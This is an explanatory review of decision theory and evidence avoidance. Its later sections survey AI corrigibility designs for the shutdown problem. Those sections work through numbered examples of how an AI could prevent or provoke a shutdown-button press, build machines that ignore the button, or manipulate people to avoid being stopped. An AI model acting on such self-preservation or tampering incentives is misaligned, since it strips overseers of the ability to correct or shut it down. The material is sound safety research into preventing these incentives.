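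Suppose that, before choosing, the agent thinks each box equally likely to hold the dollar. By Good's proof, choosing without the note would then be worth $0.50, because the proof uses the expected value of each box separately. The agent can see that any choice it makes without the note will match the psychologist's forecast, but reading the note would break that match.

In another case from the same post, the act of looking itself causes the loss. A predictor has put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to see whether it was raining, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that it wouldn't. The other box is empty in each case, and the agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. The weather doesn't affect the money. If the agent doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If it looks, it will become confident that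 she predicted this and take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by its present probabilities. The disagreement between the agent's earlier and later selves is the reverse of the one in Newcomb's problem, because here the earlier self treats the prediction as fixed and the later self treats having looked as evidence about it.

Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, calls an act symptomatic if it is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz notes that both causal and evidential decision theory can forbid gathering free evidence when the act of gathering it is symptomatic. Skyrms's extension of Good's theorem to causal agents therefore needs a further condition, that the agent learns nothing relevant from its own decision to look. But Maher also shows that causal decision theory advises against free observations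 only when the agent cannot control its future choices, so for causal agents, too, avoiding evidence is a substitute for that control.

None of this gives the walker a reason to avoid her barometer. Neither looking at it nor taking an umbrella is evidence about the air pressure, so her earlier and later selves agree about how to use the reading. An agent that treats a variable as exogenous has this problem only if its looking or its later choice is evidence about that variable.

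### Paying for good news

Evidence can also create a link that the earlier self would prefer to avoid. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She will send the agent a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. The message explains this rule.

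Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. An evidential agent therefore pays, while a causal agent refuses because the payment cannot prevent a scandal.

How often the agent gets the message depends heavily on whether it would pay. An agent that would pay gets it whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse gets it only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Before any message comes, evidential decision theory itself recommends throwing the researcher's mail away unread, and paying up to $99.6 million for the means to do so. The premise that the probabilities are the same for every act fails again, because given the message, a scandal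 has probability 0 if the agent pays and 1 if it refuses.

Soares and Fallenstein hold that Eells's defense does not apply to this case, but they do not side with causal decision theory either. In a companion case, the researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will cause a market crash unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. The crash would cost each of them at least $150 million, so she will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay. A causal agent would pay once the virus had been released, so she releases it. This agent might also wish to be unreachable, but for the ordinary reason that the researcher would have no motive to make demands it could not receive. Being reachable affects what she does, so reading her messages is not free in Ahmed and Salow's sense.

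In all these cases the agent avoids evidence to change what it will do later. Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case where the agent avoids evidence for some other reason. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture a man named John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red as well. They erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would decide the same way each time he saw red.

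John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid in the first, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein add a version where the light also varies in brightness, to avoid a dispute about memory loss. In that version, his probability of torture if he is someone who pays is about 0.867. An evidential agent pays the dollar to get this lower probability, even though people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

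John has no later choice to protect here. He is paying to spoil his own source of evidence so that bad news will mean less. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer who gets an accurate warning the day before each attack and pays for false alarms as well, so that each warning will be less upsetting. The argument that evidential agents end up richer does not justify the payment either, since John ends up poorer and no safer. In Ahmed's view, whether a theory favors burying one's head in the sand depends on what the phrase means, and in some senses every standard decision theory does. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that paying is a mistake whatever one calls it.

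### What an evidential agent wants its successor to learn

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks what an evidential agent would want its successor to find out. If Alice and Bob reason alike, they will tend to choose alike, so Alice's cooperation is evidence that Bob cooperates too. Finnveden defines Alice's influence on Bob as how much more likely Bob is to cooperate if Alice does than if she doesn't, although her choice doesn't causally affect his. To exclude predictors, Finnveden assumes that nobody can observe anything that would reveal another agent's choice in advance.

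Suppose Alice and Bob each build a program that can pay $1 to send the other person $10. Alice can build one that never pays, or one that pays if its own paying is good enough evidence that Bob's program pays. She thinks there is an even chance that Bob will build the second kind, and that two such programs would act alike. If she built the second kind, it would calculate that paying has an expected value of −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4, and pay. But Alice believes that her choice of program tells her nothing about Bob's choice or about what his program will do. She expects that paying would lose her $1 and gain her nothing, so she builds the program that never pays.

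Finnveden expects this to hold generally. An evidential agent would want its successor to help the agents it was correlated with when it built the successor, and to ignore any correlations the successor acquires later. It would still want the successor to learn more about the original correlations. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and the influence between them is either 0.5 or 0.1. Paying is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 in the first case and 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70 in the second. If the chance of the first is 80%, paying regardless is worth 0.8 × $0.50 − 0.2 × $0.70 = $0.26. If both can check first and pay only when the influence is strong, this rises to $0.40. A free check is therefore worth $0.14, which is consistent with Good's result.

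The results are stranger when influence runs in a circle, from Alice to Bob to Carol and back to Alice. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice does best to send money to Carol, who influences her, because this is evidence that Bob will likewise send money to Alice, who influences him. Now suppose that each of the three links is independently total or absent, with equal probability, and that Alice can find out about one of them before she decides.

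| Alice's rule | Expected payment | Expected receipts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send only if she influences Bob | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Send only if Carol influences her | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |

If Alice sends money only when she influences Bob, Bob's matching rule is to send it only when he influences Carol, which halves the amount Alice can expect from him. If she sends it only when Carol influences her, Bob's matching rule is to send it only when Alice influences him, and those are the only cases in which her choice affects his. She would therefore pay $0.10, the price in Finnveden's example, to learn whether Carol influences her. But she would be better off not learning whether she influences Bob if she could not help acting on that information.

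Alice must also be careful about what she takes as given when she estimates Carol's influence. If she includes her own decision, the estimate falls to zero, because Carol's choice cannot change the probability of something already certain. Finnveden shows that, as long as nobody can predict anybody, evidence that is not an effect of Alice's decision may raise or lower her estimate but does not change it on average.

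An evidential agent has more reason to be wary of new evidence if it cannot design its successor and instead chooses afresh after each new piece. The evidence might link its later self to different agents, and that self might then work for them to the earlier self's detriment. The agent might also learn too much about its bargaining position. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of gaining power, and both would benefit from an arrangement in which whoever gains it helps the other. Once Alice learns that she has power, she no longer has a reason to help Bob, so the arrangement fails. Finnveden thinks it should not be very difficult to design an agent that avoids this problem, but does not know of a neat algorithm for doing so.

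## The view that the agent should fix a policy rather than stay ignorant

An evidential agent facing Newcomb's problem would pay not to see inside the opaque box, but only because it cannot commit itself to taking that box alone whatever it sees. If it could, it would lose nothing by looking. On this view, an agent should decide in advance how to respond to each thing it might learn, so that it has no need to avoid evidence.

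### Why a larger menu is never worse

The simplest support for this view is a principle that Ahmed and Salow defend and call Conditionality. Suppose an agent can, without losing anything, make her act depend on the answer to a question, where a question is a set of possible answers of which exactly one is true. According to Conditionality, choosing among all the ways her act could depend on the answer is at least as good, by her present standards, as choosing a single act outright.

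In their example, someone must bet on heads or tails with a coin that may be biased, and the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. Suppose a machine will toss the coin tomorrow, and damp air affects the machine. Using invented numbers, the chance of rain is 0.3, and the chance of heads is 0.3 if it rains and 0.6 if it stays dry. The bettor has four options.

| Option | If it rains | If it stays dry | Chance of winning |
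|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Heads | Heads | 0.09 + 0.42 = 0.51 |
| HT | Heads | Tails | 0.09 + 0.28 = 0.37 |
| TH | Tails | Heads | 0.21 + 0.42 = 0.63 |
| TT | Tails | Tails | 0.21 + 0.28 = 0.49 |

HH and TT don't depend on the rain, so they are the two bets she started with. The new menu therefore contains the old one, and its best option must be at least as good as the old menu's best option. This proof requires only that her preferences form a consistent ranking, so it also covers most of the cautious agents whom Good's theorem does not cover.

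She doesn't have to find out whether it rains. A computer could place the bet for her according to a fact she will never learn, such as what metal the coin contains. Good's theorem doesn't cover this arrangement, but Conditionality recommends it. The possible answers must exclude one another and cover every case, or the instructions won't always work. Nobody can follow the rule "buy the car if it is Japanese, but not if it has four-wheel drive" for a Toyota Land Cruiser, and the rule gives no guidance about a Citroën 2CV.

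### What Good's theorem adds

Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two further premises, which Ahmed and Salow call Questions and Equivalence. Questions is the premise that any observation gives the complete answer to some question the agent could have specified beforehand. Equivalence is the premise that a rational agent who learns the answer and then chooses gets the same result as if she had chosen from the larger menu. If both are true, looking first is a way to make her act depend on the answer, so it cannot hurt.

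The counterexample to Questions is a clock with no markings, whose single hand points to one of 60 positions. A glance narrows the position to the true one and its two neighbors. For 60 cents each, the agent can buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd or a bet that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, she would buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves her with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the even bet and loses. If the hand is at an even number, she buys the odd bet and loses, so she knows in advance that looking will cost her 60 cents. Her possible findings overlap (such as 51 to 53 and 52 to 54), so they are not mutually exclusive answers to a single question. Conditionality still holds, because the larger menu always includes "no bet, whatever the answer".

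A critic could object that people can always tell what their evidence is, so an agent whose evidence was exactly "51 to 53" could work out that the hand was at 52. Ahmed and Salow reply only that this assumption isn't obvious, which is enough to show that Good's theorem isn't obvious either.

Equivalence fails for people with Allais's preferences and for the evidential agent in Newcomb's problem, because they choose differently after looking than they would have in advance. In each case, the agent could benefit from the larger set of options if it were able to choose one and stick to it.

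### Counterfactual mugging

Updateless choice makes Equivalence true by design. An updateless agent uses the probabilities it held before seeing the evidence to choose a policy, which assigns an act to every observation it might make, and then follows that policy. The walker with the barometer could be updateless and still take her umbrella when the needle is low, because her best policy before she looked already included doing so. Updateless agents behave unusually only when what they would do after one observation affects how well they do after another.

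Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case of this kind. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, and Omega will never repeat the offer.

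Paying now only loses $100, so causal and evidential agents both refuse. Before the toss, though, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and the policy of refusing was worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays. Staying ignorant would not achieve the same result, because Omega's request itself reveals how the coin landed, and an agent that prevented Omega from asking would never hand over the $100.

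Many people find it absurd to pay for a benefit that they already know they will not get. Defenders of paying ask them to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega had told them they would have received $10,000 if they were the kind of person who pays. They would then wish they were that kind of person. This shows that the disposition is worth having before the toss, but the dispute is over whether acting on it is rational after the coin lands tails.

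The calculation also depends on which other beings the agent thought it might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent must choose its policy before it knows which of the two it will meet, and let p be the probability of No-mega. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33.

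### A digit of pi instead of a coin

A follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid $100 on an even digit. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100. Unlike a coin toss, the digit could not have turned out differently. The post argues that an agent that hasn't calculated the digit can still weigh the two policies as it would for a coin, because it is just as unsure of the result.

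One commenter objects that Omega's side of the bargain may not be well defined. When the digit is odd, Omega must decide whether to pay the $10,000 by working out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. There may be no fact about that, just as there is no obvious fact about what someone would do if 1 were even, and the answer could depend on how Omega does the calculation. The commenter adds that the problem disappears if Omega asks what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can run the agent's program with that message as input.

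### The claim that information never has negative value

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim for agents of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account that anyone who predicts it well is in effect running the same procedure. They hold that such an agent never assigns negative expected value to information, because it always acts as it would have committed itself to act.

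One example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if she believes his promise to pay her $1,000 there, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he means it. Once he has arrived, neither a causal nor an evidential agent sees any reason to pay, so the driver will probably leave such an agent behind. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a man who would not pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A man who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. The harmful evidence is the sight of the city, which he could hardly avoid, but a functional agent can still pay after seeing it.

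The claim rests on several assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares test their agents only in situations that the agents' models describe accurately. The agent must also know which events depend on its decision procedure and which are merely correlated with it. There is no general method for finding this out, which they call perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Their formula picks one act for the observation at hand, but they prefer a version that picks whole policies. The two versions give different answers in some problems with several agents. They also acknowledge that their equations would be intractable for a realistic model of the world.

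### The price of deciding early

Critics of updateless choice argue that it doesn't remove the conflict between learning and commitment. Suppose an agent expects that Omega may one day ask it about a digit of pi. If it calculates the digit now and lets its later choices depend on the result, it will refuse to pay if the digit is even, giving up a policy worth $4,950. That is a reason not to learn the digit, but the digit could be useful in many other ways, most of which the agent cannot foresee. If it could list them all, it could calculate the digit when one of them arose, use it, and erase it afterward.

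The conflict is sharper when agents deal with each other. Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 10 and the second loses 10. If they crash, each loses 100. A driver who waits to see what the other does and then chooses her best response will never crash. But an opponent who knows this will go straight, so she will lose 10. If she instead commits to going straight and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the other driver will then swerve, she expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is better than losing 10. If the other driver has the same beliefs, both commit and both lose 100.

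Each driver has a reason to commit before she thinks hard about her opponent, because thinking could persuade her that the opponent won't give way, and a driver who can be persuaded of that is easy to exploit. She therefore fixes her policy while her opinions are still crude. Learning everything first and deciding afterward which parts to act on would protect her only if that decision didn't depend on what she had learned, in which case she would have fixed her policy in advance. Otherwise her opponent could exploit the decision as before.

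Defenders reply that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information. Such an agent responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so it can calculate the digit and still pay. Learning itself could harm it only if someone set out to punish it for having learned something. The critics accept this, but now object to how the agent chooses its policy. It must still decide, from its early beliefs, which of its acts will depend on which evidence, and no rule for doing so works well for all early beliefs. Two updateless agents that start from different beliefs may settle on policies that clash.

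Fixing a policy removes the reason to stay ignorant, at least for an agent that can keep to it. But the agent's early beliefs then govern everything it does later, however much it learns in between.

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives an example of how badly this can turn out for an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT). Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always based on the same coin toss. The agent pays every time, because by its original probabilities the deal is as good in the hundredth week as in the first. By then it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a coin toss result that it has long known didn't happen.

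Demski also imagines an agent that initially gave a 50% chance to waking up among lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards admire agents that update in the ordinary way, and reward those whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. For this agent, a policy of paying Omega is worth half of $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards would give. If they would give more than $4,950, the agent refuses Omega on Earth, even after a lifetime without seeing a lizard. An agent needs to start with a wide range of hypotheses to learn what world it is in, and that range will include many possibilities as strange as this one.

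Demski describes a possible compromise called Eventual Learning. At each moment, the agent follows the policy that looks best given the beliefs it held at some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward without limit. An agent that always used its beliefs from a year before would meet this condition. It would pay Omega on any coin tossed within the past year. If Omega kept asking for payment on the same toss, the agent would stop after about 52 weeks and $5,200, although its original self would have wanted it to continue. Demski does not insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an earlier proposal with a narrower exception, under which the agent revises its starting beliefs only when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reconsiders how to set such beliefs.

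### Agents that cannot work out a whole policy

So far the agent has had time to compare complete policies, but the number of policies grows very fast. With two available acts and 30 possible observations, there are 2³⁰ of them, which is more than a billion. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that nobody could feasibly build a powerful agent that settles all its responses in one big calculation. They compare two rules, both of which use the expected utility E calculated from the agent's original probabilities:

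Whole policy: choose the policy π that maximizes E(u | the agent's policy is π).

Single response: on seeing o, choose the act a that maximizes E(u | the agent does a on seeing o).

The single-response rule is much easier to follow, because the agent considers only the observation it has actually made. The agent is still updateless, so it can pay Omega, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and the experimenters erase its memory of the first press but tell it which press it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability q to its other press being green, then pressing green is worth $10 × q and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − q). Whenever q is below one third, it presses red, although the best policy is to press green twice.

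Another approach is to choose a procedure instead of an act. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an AI that cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi but must write a program that has far more computing power and will face Omega on its behalf. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI thinks odd and even are equally likely, it will take the bet by writing a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

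However, the AI would not want its program to ignore the digit in every case. If someone offers a straight bet of $1 at even odds on whether the digit is odd, guessing is worth nothing on average and calculating first is worth $1. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an agent that handles both cases. The agent chooses which program to run next, rather than which act to take, using probabilities that leave the digit open. For the straight bet, the best program calculates the digit and bets accordingly, while for Omega's request it simply pays.

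*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) applies a similar idea to agents that reason with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to pick a policy for using the results of a much longer run. It can therefore keep calculating without losing the benefits of commitment. The post describes this as a workaround that offers little of the insight a real solution should. The agent must also decide how long the first run should last. If it stops too early, it may pick a policy based on beliefs as crude as those of the two drivers, and if it runs long enough to find the digit, it will pick a policy of refusing Omega.

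## The view that a shutdown button should be treated as exogenous on purpose

An updateless agent pays Omega because it considers how its choices affect the way others treat it. AI safety researchers have tried to build agents that ignore one such effect, the effect of their actions on whether someone presses their shutdown button. An agent could usually influence this, for example by hiding its mistakes from its programmers or by cutting a wire, but the researchers want it to plan as though it could not.

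### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that takes an action, a₁, observes whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then takes a second action, a₂. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal task and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function, U, that meets five conditions. The agent should shut down if they press the button. It should have no incentive to prevent a press, and none to cause one. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise it should pursue U_N.

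The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. As an invented example, suppose the agent's task is worth 10 if it can carry on, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can change that chance to 0.1 or 0.9 by diverting some effort, which lowers the value of the task to 9. Whether it raises the chance, lowers it or leaves it alone depends on how much value U_S assigns to shutting down.

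| Value of shutting down after a press | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent works to prevent a press if shutting down is worth too little to it, and to cause one if shutting down is worth too much. In this example, it leaves the button alone only if the value lies between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range shrinks toward 10 as interference gets easier. The programmers cannot solve the problem by choosing 10 in advance, because the agent's prospects will change. If it wins a lottery, its task becomes worth more and it has a reason to prevent a press. If its prospects get worse, it has a reason to seek one, and an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm so that the programmers will press it.

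Soares and colleagues also reject adding a penalty for tampering. The agent would still gain by finding a kind of tampering that the penalty's definition missed, so it would search for one, and they want an agent with no incentive to search. They study the button as a simple model of correction in general, and do not expect to use these methods to fit buttons to real machines.

### Utility indifference

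The first design they examine comes from Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper. It adds a correction to the utility of shutting down:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part of f gives the agent what it would have expected to get without a press, and the second takes away what it expects to get from U_S. Both cases therefore have the same expected value, whatever the first action:

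E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

If the agent wins the lottery, its compensation rises by the same amount, so it will not give up anything to change the chance that the button is pressed. If the button is pressed, the agent still shuts down, because the compensation f does not depend on the second action a₂ and therefore does not change how U_S ranks those actions.

This design puts the exogeneity in the utility function. The agent's predictive model can assign the correct probability to a press, but until the agent sees whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and is certain there will be no press.

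The formula conditions on the button not being pressed, which can give the agent a reason to cause a press. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Watching is worth 5. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The agent treats an unpressed button as evidence about something else, just as the walker treats a high needle. An agent that could not reach the button might instead commit to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button. Soares and colleagues compare this to the complaint that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", and suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem.

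They consider another fault harder to fix. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would lower U_N from 100 to 99. If the machines don't obey, a press leads to an accident that lowers U_S from 0 to −1,000. Since f subtracts the agent's expected U_S, the expected loss from the accident cancels out. Disobedient machines are worth 100 to the agent whether or not the button is pressed, and obedient ones are worth 99, so it builds disobedient ones. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in U_N and however large the loss in U_S.

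### Holtman's correction terms

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) offers a way to repair the indifference approach. It simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining effort on lobbying. An electric car is always worth 1. A petrol car is worth 2 until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterward. Without lobbying, the public presses the button after six steps.

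An uncorrected agent obeys the button but lobbies to delay the press. If one step of lobbying delays the press by two steps, the agent lobbies about every other step and the press never comes. Holtman then varies the value of an electric car after the press, with each step of lobbying moving the press by 0.6 steps. When that value is 1.5 or less, the agent lobbies for a later press. When it is 2.5 or more, the agent lobbies for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it doesn't lobby. If people waited until the press to choose this value, the agent could lobby them about that too. Holtman, following Armstrong, therefore has the agent calculate the balancing amount itself when the press comes. As in utility indifference, the design puts the exogeneity in the utility function by transforming the agent's rewards.

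Holtman claims that the design meets all five conditions and proves that it works in a large class of "non-hostile" universes, which contain no force strong enough to break the safety features. According to the paper, the agent even has an incentive to protect the main parts of its safety layer. However, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list Holtman's work among the versions of utility indifference and say that no algorithm so far satisfies all the criteria in *Corrigibility*, though the algorithm they analyze is the older one. Holtman also reports a later example of an agent that provably meets every condition but is still harder to correct than one would like.

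### Causal indifference

The arm that presses the button on tails appeals to an agent that conditions on the button. It does nothing for an agent that intervenes on it, because do(unpressed) leaves the coin as it was, just as pushing the walker's needle leaves the weather as it was. Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, uses two such interventions. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

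q · E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(pressed)],

where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Building the arm is now worth no more than watching, because the chance of heads is one half either way.

The second term also gives the agent a reason to build obedient machines. With q at one half, disobedient machines score 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450, and obedient ones score 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 0 = 49.5. An agent using utility indifference acts as if the button won't be pressed, whereas this agent prepares for both possibilities. It also gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed.

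The button can be made exogenous in the planning step, where the agent applies do() when comparing policies, or in the utility function. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* puts the exogeneity in the utility function, using a three-sided die. A hidden mechanism holds the button up with a very small probability, pushes it down with the same probability, and otherwise does nothing. The agent's utility counts U_N in the first case, U_S in the second, and nothing in the third. Force applied to the button makes no difference in the first two cases, so the agent has no reason to press the button or guard it, and its forecasts can still be accurate.

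The same post describes two flaws. One is that the agent takes bad bets, because it plans as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether anyone pushes it. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that the button will almost certainly be pressed, and a stranger asks for one paperclip now in return for two if the button stays up. If U_N counts paperclips and U_S ignores them, accepting gains the agent a paperclip under do(unpressed) and doesn't change U_S under do(pressed). The agent therefore accepts, and almost certainly loses its paperclip.

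The other flaw is more dangerous. Suppose the humans would respond to a jammed button by bombing the machine. The first term rewards the agent for doing well at its task when the button stays up, which includes cases where people have pushed the button, it has jammed, and they are about to bomb the machine. The agent therefore has a reason to manipulate them beforehand so that they won't. They could promise not to bomb it, but according to the post, that solution is brittle and unrealistic.

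Indifference to the button doesn't make an agent careful with it. *stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a similar agent that ignores a hand moving toward the button but switches off after a press. The agent would make no serious effort to press the button, but it also wouldn't avoid standing on it if someone left it on the floor.

### Ignoring effects through one channel

Causal indifference leaves the designers to choose q. Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, instead let the agent's own behavior determine how likely a press is, and then have it choose as though that likelihood were fixed. Let d be a probability distribution over actions, and let p_d(b) be the chance that the button ends up in state b when the agent draws its action from d. The value of switching to another distribution d′ is

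v_d(d′) = Σ_b p_d(b) · E[U | do(b), d′].

An action drawn from d determines the button, and a separate action drawn from d′ determines everything else. The distribution d is a solution if no d′ has a higher value than d. A solution always exists, and finding one is equivalent to finding an equilibrium in a game.

Taylor and Olah illustrate the rule with four actions. The utility function counts paperclips if the button is unpressed and rewards shutting down if it is pressed.

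| Action | What happens to the button | Value given "unpressed" | Value given "pressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of a press. Shutting down at once is worth 10p, which is never less than the 5p for pressing first. Making 10 paperclips is worth 10(1 − p), which is never less than the 9(1 − p) for destroying the button. But if the agent always shuts down, p is 0 and making paperclips looks better, and if it always makes 10 paperclips, p is 1 and shutting down looks better. The only solution is to do each half the time, so that p is one half and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

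This mixture is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the planning model, but it is actually worth 0. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, but it has made no paperclips. Somebody presses the button if it makes 10 paperclips, and then they count for nothing. Destroying the button would have been worth 9, and the agent can work this out. It still doesn't destroy the button, because its planning step treats the button as exogenous and so gives an action no credit for keeping the button unpressed.

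A longer game has ten steps. At each step, the agent may make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down permanently. Once there are eight paperclips, a human presses the button if it still exists, and the agent can see the press. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if it is.

Taylor and Olah suggested that the agent make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shut down, for a planning value of 5. A commenter pointed out that, given a 50% chance of a press, the agent does better by making eight paperclips and looking at the button, then shutting down if it was pressed and making two more if it wasn't. That is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the suggested mixture is not a solution.

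The corrected solution again mixes two policies. Shutting down at the start is worth 10p. Making paperclips until the button is pressed is worth 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p. The two are equal when p = 5/9, so the agent makes paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down at the start with probability 4/9. The planning value is 10 × 5/9 = 50/9, or about 5.6. The real value is 10/9, or about 1.1, because the agent gets 2 when it makes paperclips and nothing when it shuts down at the start. Making seven paperclips and then stopping would have had a real value of 7.

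The designs so far are closely related. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* points out that setting q close to 1 in the causal formula gives a variant of utility indifference. Setting the weights to the true probabilities of the two button states under the agent's own policy gives Taylor and Olah's rule.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a simpler rule. An ordinary agent with background evidence e plans using P(b | a, e), the probability of button state b given its action a. The post replaces this with P(b | e), which doesn't depend on the action, so the button is exogenous in the probabilities the agent uses for planning. But calculating P(b | e) requires an assumption about how the agent will behave. If it is assumed to act at random, people might never need the button, and the agent would be confident that no one will press it. A later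 comment points out that the agent could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it lost. Because the rule still conditions the outcome on the button, an unpressed button would imply a winning ticket, which brings back the problem with the arm.

### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell, in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, replace the weighted sum with a negotiation. Their AI contains two subagents, each with its own utility function and its own assumption about the button:

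Subagent 1 maximizes E[U_N | do(unpressed), observations].

Subagent 2 maximizes E[U_S | do(pressed), observations].

At each step the two subagents must agree on an action, and if either vetoes it, the AI takes a default action. They can also bargain and make binding contracts. If people can press the button at any of several times, the AI would have one subagent for each possible time of the first press and one for the case where nobody ever presses it.

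Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that the subagents will bet all their influence on the button. Subagent 1 plans as if the button will not be pressed, so it gives up all control after a press in return for full control without one. Subagent 2 makes the opposite trade. They also expect that once the button's state is known, the subagent that bet on that state will control the AI, which will then shut down if the button was pressed and work normally otherwise.

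They also claim that no action before the button is pressed can be worse than the default for either subagent. For example, subagent 2 would veto a proposal to build a machine that would resist shutdown. They are least sure of their remaining claim that the AI will not manipulate the button. Neither subagent thinks anything can affect the button, but bets with outsiders who have ordinary beliefs might give the AI a reason to interfere with it.

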